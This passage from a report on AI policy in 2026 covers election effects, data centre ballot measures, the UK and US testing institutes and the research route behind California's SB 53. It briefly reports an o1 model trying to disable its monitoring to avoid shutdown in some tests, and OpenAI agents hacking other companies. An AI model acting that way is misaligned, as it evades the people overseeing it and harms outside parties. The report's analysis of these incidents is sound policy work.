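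The AI networks' threats seem to have worked less well. Politico wrote after the Bores race that industry super PACs had lost their "fear factor". In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite White House pressure, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign, and won his state Senate race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

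The spending could still have made other legislators back down, and they would have little reason to announce it. Bores and Fiefia are visible because they did not back down. Leading the Future also says it is planning for several elections, and a legislator who has to run again in 2028 may still take a $20 million balance seriously.

Voters can frighten politicians without help from a super PAC. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo noted that the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races airing ads against technology companies or data centres. These candidates seem to have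 concluded that the issue would win votes, whatever the AI networks did.

### Did voters care about AI?

Polls appear to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also reported that a majority told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue. But Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

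The two results are compatible if the pollsters asked different questions. People can call many issues a major factor when asked about each one separately, but they can choose only one as the issue that mattered most. Similarly, in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, taken before the summer's hacking incidents, AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

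A politician could reasonably conclude that most voters dislike how AI is developing, but that few of them will choose a candidate for that reason alone. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. This suggests that voters would accept AI regulation, but it is weaker evidence that they would vote out legislators who don't regulate it.

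### The data centre measures

Voters affected AI most directly through local ballot measures. The side opposing development won 40 of the 41 measures on data centres across ten states. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

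*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 measures in Ohio alone. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts of power. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, instead placed financial and operating conditions on large developers that want tax breaks.

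Some ballot measures on data centres are advisory, so a local council may well follow the result but doesn't have to. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes advisory questions alongside bans, power limits, and votes on zoning and agreements with developers. Some of the seven Illinois measures were advisory. When voters rejected a proposal to allow a data centre, they usually left the existing rules unchanged.

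The binding measures are policy changes, and their effect is clearer than that of any super PAC in this election. If a majority approves a ban, it becomes law without further approval from a committee, governor or court. But the ban applies only within the town, and a developer can look for a site elsewhere. The measures also don't affect how companies train or test models in existing data centres.

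The campaigns for these measures came mainly from people with local complaints. Residents put some of the measures on the ballot, and local governments put others there. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. Voters also worried about water, noise and land use. A person could vote for a ban for any of these reasons without having an opinion on whether AI companies such as Anthropic should hire outside auditors.

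A measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody nearby has proposed a data centre or because opponents have already organised, so the 41 places were not a random sample of the country either. Winning 40 of the 41 is therefore weaker evidence of national opinion than it seems, although a Gallup survey in May also found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

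The AI researcher David Krueger argued in a Fortune commentary that the midterms weren't really about data centres and that voters want a pause on AI itself. The evidence partly supports this. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres, and he saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". But voters were not asked about a pause, and someone who objects to a data centre nearby may not object to one in another state.

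The measures could still slow frontier AI if they encourage larger governments to follow. Goldman Sachs warned investors the next morning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. Moratoria on that scale would limit the computing power available for new models more than any state safety law has, but they would not make any particular model safer.

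### Forecasts for the new Congress

The members of Congress elected in November take office in January 2027, so they have not yet changed any law. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules for frontier developers. He expects the stronger bill to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and to override fewer state laws than the FRONTIER Act would. He also expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less, and thinks even a national moratorium on data centres may be possible.

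Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, has similar ambitions. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she treats the data centre votes and exit polls as a demand for AI rules and promises to strengthen the bill. The results don't fully support this reading, but politicians often act on their own interpretation of an election. Her decision in November to let stricter state laws stand is better evidence for the effect of the Democratic victory than for that of AI super PACs.

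In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect Democrats to divide over AI because many different kinds of Democrat won, and they agree little about what to do. A member who campaigned against data centres may have to choose between a bill on electricity prices and jobs and one on catastrophic risk, which may not be what voters had in mind.

The president also keeps a great deal of power. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need only four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him, even if every Democrat voted to override. Hashim thinks the defeat, and softer opposition from AI companies, could persuade Trump to sign a law he would have rejected a year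 earlier, but does not consider this certain.

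## Do people and institutions inside government have more effect than outside pressure?

An election changes who makes decisions about AI, but the winners may know little about the subject. Some advocates have therefore tried to put expertise inside government by pressing for new public bodies that can test AI models, and by placing or advising staff in existing bodies.

### How Britain got a testing institute

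On 13 March 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In April it gave the taskforce £100 million. The aim was largely economic, since ministers wanted Britain to have its own AI capability and to use AI widely. But by November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests the most capable models for dangers. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the first publicly backed AI safety institute in the world.

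The first open letter of 2023 appeared nine days after the government announced the taskforce, so the letters can't be why the government created it. They could have helped change its purpose, but several people close to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also wanted that change. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote in the Financial Times in April that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and should slow down. Sunak made him chair of the taskforce in June. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, worked on both the institute and the Bletchley summit. Outside government, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called in June for a national laboratory to research and test advanced AI.

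The letters may have helped, but Sunak's advisers probably had more influence on his decision to set up a testing body rather than propose a law or offer a research grant. They faced little resistance, though, because Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world in some part of AI and the body needed no new law.

### A new government and a new name

Labour won the general election of July 2024. Within weeks the new government shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it kept the institute. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had promised to establish it in law. The government had not done so by November 2026.

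Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Jennings-Trace's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes an official statement that the institute's work "won't change". That was mostly true of its work on catastrophic risk, but it would not have reassured anyone who had hoped the institute would investigate discrimination.

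The timing suggests a diplomatic motive as well. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". The British institute depended on American companies, so "security" was a less risky word.

### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. The Biden administration put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

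President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but kept the institute. In June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months, though an official said the job had always been temporary. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting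 to the White House.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | No published figure found |
| Money | £100 million for the original taskforce; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
| Power in statute to demand a model | None | None |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | No permanent director |
| Current work | Testing models, advising the prime minister, proposing international standards | Testing models, increasingly for the White House |

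The staff figure for Britain comes from the AI Security Institute itself. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports $161 million in new British funding, 16 times the US centre's annual appropriation. The comparison is rough, because Britain may spend the money over several years and the US centre can draw on the rest of NIST. Even so, the British institute is clearly much better funded, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers.

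### What have the institutes changed?

Both institutes have led companies to fix particular faults. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, citing the annual report of the institute's own department.

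Companies' own testers, and the private testers they hire, would also have found some of these faults. Government testers can add to this work when a test needs classified knowledge, for example about weapons. Either way, a company that repairs a fault changes its product, not policy.

The British institute has had more influence on how other governments test AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free software for evaluating models. Other countries might have created such bodies anyway after ChatGPT, but it is less likely that so many would have chosen the same design and software.

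The AI Security Institute's clearest influence on a head of government came in November 2026. Its directors had warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI systems that build their own successors, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). On 30 November Burnham quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee: AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors "remain highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quoted their view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

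The same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to agree on when Britain leads the G20 in 2027:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
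- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's quotation proves that the institute shaped what he said, but it is weaker evidence that the institute influenced his decision. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had just forced the pensions ministry's services offline. He also asked the institute to publish its letter, so he may have wanted expert backing for something he already meant to do.

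The announcement contained no binding rules for frontier developers. The government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but its planned amendment concerned a review of whether the bill should cover government services. That is much weaker than the power to shut down dangerous AI systems that ControlAI's allies had proposed for the same bill.

Still, the episode shows that an institute can give a government advice that a campaign can't. In September, when more than 70 politicians asked Burnham to ban superintelligence, his government refused. In November his own experts told him that control might fail, and he put the subject at the top of his G20 agenda. Their request was much smaller than a ban, and hacking incidents over the summer had made him more receptive to it. But without the institute, he would have had to rely on companies, academics and campaigners to judge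 how close the danger was, and most of them have something to gain from what he concludes.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Placing one person in government requires only a willing office, rather than the government cooperation needed to create an institute. Congressional offices have tight budgets and few staff with technical training, so many accept fellows whose pay comes from elsewhere.

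TechCongress has placed technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2016, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, teaches them how government works, and helps them find a post in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. The host office chooses the fellow and supervises the work.

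In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation (now Coefficient Giving), was funding Horizon fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees important to AI policy. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics said a donor worried about future catastrophes was buying influence over Congress. They feared legislators would neglect the harm AI was already doing, and might adopt licensing rules that protected the leading companies, some of which had ties to the foundation.

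Horizon replied that funders had no part in choosing or placing fellows, and that it took no positions on policy itself. This answers the charge that a donor was instructing fellows, but a donor can have influence without giving instructions. A foundation that pays for fellows who specialise in AI decides which subjects an office gets free help with. This help is a "legislative subsidy", like the one lobbyists provide. People who apply for such a fellowship are also likely to be more worried about AI than the average congressional aide.

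Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The same objections apply to this arrangement and to Horizon's, and so does the defence that host offices supervise the fellows.

Neither critics nor supporters of fellowships have good evidence of their effects on policy. A fellow's best work goes out under a legislator's name, and no published study seems to compare offices with fellows to similar offices without them. Fellowships may also have their largest effect years later, when former fellows hold permanent jobs, and by then it is hard to tell whether they would have had the same careers without the programme.

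### The case for private work

In 2026, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) argued that people worried about AI undervalue private work with ministries because they rarely see it. CeSIA is a non-profit that works on policy in Paris and in international forums, and about 70% of its work is private, such as memos written for a single official.

On this account, newcomers tend to treat a meeting as their only chance, so they deliver a prepared warning whatever the official needs. This is a reasonable risk with legislators, because there are hundreds of them. In a ministry, only three or four people may matter, and they all know one another. CeSIA instead finds out what an official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it isn't CeSIA's main concern. After weeks or months of useful notes and introductions, the official starts to ask for advice, and CeSIA can then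 raise its main concerns with someone who trusts it.

The argument depends on the country. France has a powerful president, and much of its AI law comes from the European Union, so briefing a cabinet adviser there has more effect than briefing a member of parliament. Legislators matter more in Britain, and much more in an American state, as Scott Wiener's bills showed. But the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues found that the American president has a large influence, which fits CeSIA's view of where decisions are made.

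It is much harder to show that private advice changed those decisions. CeSIA says it secured questions about whistleblower protection and risk thresholds in the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, and changes to a UNESCO draft on "red lines" for AI. Anyone can check whether a published text contains these items, but finding out who put them there would require drafts and emails that officials have little reason to release. Neither example is strictly a policy change, because companies answer the Hiroshima questions voluntarily and the UNESCO text was a draft.

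CeSIA also has an interest in the conclusion, since part of its argument is that funders give too little to work they can't see. The argument opens with a list of important outcomes that it credits to insiders, but CeSIA's co-founder concedes that the organization was not present for most of them and that outside pressure may have created the conditions for them. Another person who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused even the successes for which it claimed partial credit.

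One of CeSIA's main measures of success is how often official documents cite its recommendations. A critic at ControlAI objected that officials cite what they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that CeSIA is good at predicting policy rather than influencing it. Private work also lacks the public criticism that a badly argued open letter gets. An official who receives a bad memo may just stop replying, and may trust the next advocate less. Advisers who want to be invited back also have a reason to leave out unwelcome news.

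If private access works as well as CeSIA thinks, that may not be good news for safety groups, because industry has far more of it, judging by the count of British ministerial meetings.

### What makes an institution last?

Both institutes survived a change of governing party without a basis in statute, which is usually suggested as the way to protect such bodies. Nor is a statute enough to keep an institution open. In 1972 Congress passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on science. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office and it closed, although the law remained on the books. The Congressional Budget Office, created in 1974, has been more secure, partly because committees need its cost estimates for their bills.

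So it seems to matter more whether powerful people need the institution's work. The British institute has made itself useful to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she also became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The change of name also gave security officials a reason to defend the institute.

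The US centre has found powerful users too, but as the White House came to want more testing of frontier models in 2026, it also took more control of the people who do the testing. This may make the centre safer from closure, but outsiders can't judge research that it doesn't publish, and staff who report to the president's aides may find it harder to deliver a result the president dislikes. A statute could help by setting the centre's duties and its place in government.

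Support from both parties has helped in both countries. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to put the US centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so later Congresses could still give the centre less.

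Broad support also has a drawback. Each new government changed the institute it inherited and dropped "safety" from the institute's name. Both institutes survived, but their founders lost some influence over what they were for.

### Depending on the companies

Neither institute can test a model before release unless the developer provides it. Relying on voluntary access let the British institute start work within months, without waiting for a law. Companies may also share more with a friendly expert than with a regulator that could fine them.

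But access can disappear quickly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

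The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, that the administration had then changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. During that time, the best-funded government testing body in the world had no way to insist on seeing the models it was founded to test. No public evidence shows that British pressure caused the reversal.

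Dependence can also affect what an institute is willing to say. On the day Britain renamed its institute, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. Officials who want a company's products, investment and access to its unreleased models have reason not to embarrass it. Many of the institute's senior staff also came from the laboratories they now test. They could hardly do the job without that experience, but it may lead them to see problems as their former colleagues do.

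A British law requiring access would help only partly. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company could then release its models there later, and the US government could still forbid it to share them. Even so, a legal power would give the institute a stronger position than goodwill does. The institute can't grant itself that power, so ministers would have to bring a bill to Parliament. So far, neither the institute's standing inside government nor ControlAI's campaign outside it has persuaded them to.

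## When does research reach the text of a law or rule?

Most research on AI policy comes from outside government, from sources such as academics, think tanks, charities and AI companies. For a finding to end up in a law or rule, somebody usually has to shorten it into a brief, an official has to need it, a drafter has to turn it into legal wording, and a legislature or agency has to adopt that wording. California's SB 53 is one of the few AI laws for which outsiders can follow most of these steps, because many of the documents are public.

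### From a test result to a clause

In late 2024, outside testers gave OpenAI's o1 model a goal and led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing that goal. The model tried to switch off the monitoring in 5% of the tests.

The following June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cited this result alongside similar ones from other models. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report after vetoing SB 1047. It concluded that oversight should cover how companies use models internally as well as the products they release, and noted that biosecurity rules already cover research inside laboratories.

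Two officials needed the report. Newsom had demanded evidence, and Senator Scott Wiener wanted a bill that Newsom would sign. SB 53 now requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" is also in the report. The phrase is short and common in AI safety research, so the match could be a coincidence. But the bill's sponsors told legislators that the requirement on internal use directly mirrored the report, according to an analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee. Together, the shared phrase and the sponsors' statement come close to what researchers who use process tracing call a "smoking gun".

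The September amendments weakened the clause. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. Now they only have to send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index also reached the law, partly through the researcher who led it. The index scored 14 developers on how much they disclose, and they averaged 31% for explaining how they reduce risks. Rishi Bommasani led the index and then became a lead writer of the California report, which cites it repeatedly. The sponsors of SB 53 said some of the disclosures it requires mirror parts of the index.

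### What the law took and what it left out

Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academics, businesses and non-profits each sent at least a quarter of them. The final report offers principles for officials to consider and takes no position on any bill. The table compares the main principles with SB 53, using the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of the bill from just before it passed.

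| What the report recommended | What SB 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose how developers assess and reduce risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Close |
| Disclose testing done before release, including by outsiders | Large developers must publish summaries and state how far outside evaluators took part | Close |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers must report; any member of the public may | Close |
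| Define incidents narrowly at first, then review the definition | Defines four narrow kinds of incident, with no regular review of the list | Partial |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protects them, but only if they are employees working on safety risks | Partial |
| Make it possible to update thresholds and replace the measures behind them | A state department advises the legislature each year | Partial |
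| Avoid generic thresholds based on company size | Puts most duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, if they also pass a computing threshold | Poor |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | Nothing | None |
| Disclose where training data come from and how widely people use a model | Nothing | None |

The report also supported independent evaluation, but the audits in SB 53 were still dropped. Newsom later signed a voluntary alternative, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent bodies to assess AI systems. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says it puts one of the panel's main recommendations into law. But the bill was already before the legislature when the final report came out, so the report probably did more to help it pass than to inspire it.

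Opponents of SB 53 also used the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted its warning that company-size thresholds can miss small firms that build dangerous models. They had a point, but they left out a passage that says a revenue threshold may be appropriate if legislators want to shield start-ups.

Their other quotation supported their argument less well. They objected to the confidential summaries by citing advice to be careful when disclosing specific vulnerabilities. That advice was about making details public, whereas the report says companies can give sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

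### How much credit does the report deserve?

SB 1047 already contained safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and Bommasani and colleagues mention it as an earlier attempt to make safety practices more transparent. Several ideas therefore went from SB 1047, which was vetoed, into their report and then into a new bill. The report mainly added the approval of experts the governor had chosen. It may also have added details such as letting the public report incidents, since SB 1047 had only required developers to report them.

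The sponsors' letter matches four of the report's recommendations to parts of SB 53. This is weaker evidence of the report's influence than it looks, because the sponsors wanted Newsom's signature and so had good reason to cite his own experts either way. The report's three leaders were more restrained, saying in a statement released by the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

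### Evidence in public comments

Few researchers get a request from a governor, but anyone can send comments to a US agency when it asks for them.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied who brings evidence to federal agencies through public comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten agencies. After they removed very short comments, copies from mass campaigns and extra attachments, 2,664 remained. They used language models to find and classify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

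| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, although these can range from blog posts to serious technical reports. The business category includes every kind of company, so the figures don't measure how AI developers in particular behave.

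About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review. Every type of commenter routinely cited them. As a result, AI research can reach an agency soon after researchers finish it, but officials often have to judge a paper's quality themselves.

Over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, made 55% of these self-citations. Because civil society groups cite many kinds of source, Tran and colleagues call them "honest brokers" who widen the choices open to officials. That description is generous, since a group can cite laws, news reports and academic papers that all support the same conclusion.

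Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and the other research they cite is mixed. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to defend their rules in court. In other studies, businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters did. If that also holds for AI, businesses have more influence on the rules while citing less evidence.

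In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined what three governments did with public submissions on AI. They classified all respondents, studied how each government had advertised its consultation, and searched for published signs that it had used the submissions.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Models with open weights | National AI roadmap |
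| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Time allowed | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals | Individuals | Academics |
| Published response | A report linking concerns to planned actions | No account of how comments affected the final report | A claim that comments had improved the roadmap |

Six days after the consultation closed, Colombia published a final roadmap with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the roadmap does not identify any resulting changes.

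Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. This is too harsh on Australia, which answered particular submissions and set up a temporary expert group after respondents asked for specialist oversight. Their method can also miss influence that nobody wrote down. The US agency advised against immediate restrictions on open models, which is roughly what many anonymous commenters wanted, though it might have reached that view anyway. None of the three consultations concerned the text of a binding rule, so they are weak evidence of how often comments change one.

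### Do officials act on research they have seen?

Governments may ignore research because officials haven't heard of it, don't believe it, or find it too much trouble to act on. Two studies of local government help tell these explanations apart.

*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In another, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session about evidence that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, the session had raised the chance that a municipality was sending such letters by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 30%.

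That is a large effect for one short meeting. But a reminder letter costs very little, brings in money and has no organised opponents, and a mayor can introduce it without a new law. A safety rule for AI companies has none of these advantages, so the Brazilian result is probably near the best a researcher could hope for.

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists, mostly to improve letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, even though they had chosen to run the trials and had results for their own residents.

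Adoption depended most on whether the city had changed a message it already sent, and stronger results did not make it much more likely. Cities adopted about 67% of changes to existing messages, compared with about 12% of new messages created for a trial. If a city already sends a bill every month, it only has to keep the new wording. A new message needs staff and funding, and can easily disappear when the trial ends.

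### What makes a brief usable

The city study suggests looking for a decision that officials already have to make. In California, for example, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department must consult academics as well as industry. A researcher who has found a better measure of danger than computing power could send it two pages with the definition to change, the evidence and the replacement text.

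The first of these recommendations is due by 1 January 2027, so a study that begins now will have to aim for the following year. The California report came out on 17 June 2025, when SB 53 had passed the Senate but the Assembly could still amend it. October would have been too late to affect the bill.

Ready-made wording saves officials work and makes a proposal harder to misunderstand. The California report contained little such wording. It discussed four kinds of threshold at length without drafting one, so the bill's supporters had to turn its principles into clauses. This gave them a lot of freedom over what to include, but it also allowed opponents to argue that the bill had departed from the report.

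Officials rarely have time to check a study, so they have to trust the person who brings it. Newsom would have found it hard to dismiss experts he had picked. The Brazilian researchers worked with the national association of municipalities, which mayors already knew. A group that officials don't already trust may do better to have a respected academic or former official present its findings, as long as it discloses in the brief who paid for the work.

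No experiment has tested these four features separately on AI legislation. The Brazilian study compared mayors invited to the session with mayors who weren't, so we can't tell from it whether the host, the subject or the format made the difference.

### Can demands for evidence delay rules?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that asking for too much evidence can favour inaction. Some risks are hard to document before they cause harm, and tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. On this view, an AI company can always say that the science is not settled. Tran and colleagues add that businesses make little use of evidence in their own comments, which is hard to reconcile with industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

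Rules made early, on little evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave a government unprepared. The International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts helped write, calls this an "evidence dilemma".

Bommasani and colleagues accept the demand for evidence but define evidence broadly, to include experiments, simulations and the history of other industries. They point out that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They also recommend laws that produce evidence, such as requirements to disclose test results and report incidents. A government can adopt these laws while experts still disagree about the size of the risks.

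I think this is the best reply, but it only works if the law collects the right evidence. California officials said SB 53's incident reporting rule did not require a report on OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. A government can also keep collecting information without ever acting on it. The report mentions the criticism that disclosure rules can become "transparency washing", where companies publish more but change little.

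California's experience supports both sides. A year passed between Newsom's veto and his signing of a weaker law, but the evidence grew stronger in that time. For instance, between the report's draft and final versions, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make weapons.

Another objection to that example is that much of the evidence comes from the industry under discussion. Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company usually has more reason to play down danger than to admit it, so its admission that a product may be dangerous is fairly credible. Its assurance of safety deserves less trust, especially if it chose the tests and decided which results to publish.

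Outside researchers could check such assurances, but many companies' terms of service have restricted safety testing, and a researcher who breaks them risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter requesting legal and technical protection for this work. The California report supported such protection, but SB 53 lets companies decide whether to offer it.

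## Why did the White House turn towards AI oversight in 2026?

In its first year, the second Trump administration treated AI rules mainly as an obstacle. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, lifted export controls on AI chips and, in December 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The Week's *AI*, a roundup of press commentary, links these decisions to the advice of David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI czar. But between May and September 2026, the administration ordered a testing scheme for frontier models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and persuaded six companies to promise outside audits.

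Before the White House turned towards oversight, the government's testing centre, CAISI, was already testing models that companies chose to share, and most of the new measures are voluntary too. A writer at The Verge therefore overstated the change a little by saying the administration had "pulled a 180".

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whom it legally bound |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Mythos model can find and exploit hidden software flaws | Nobody |
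| 4 May | The New York Times reports that the White House may order vetting of new models | Nobody |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of the order | Nobody |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts access to two Anthropic models | Anthropic, until 30 June |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked other companies | Nobody |
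| 3 August | The administration says its testing framework is finished | No company |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with Trump | Nobody |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines for the accord | Nobody |

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

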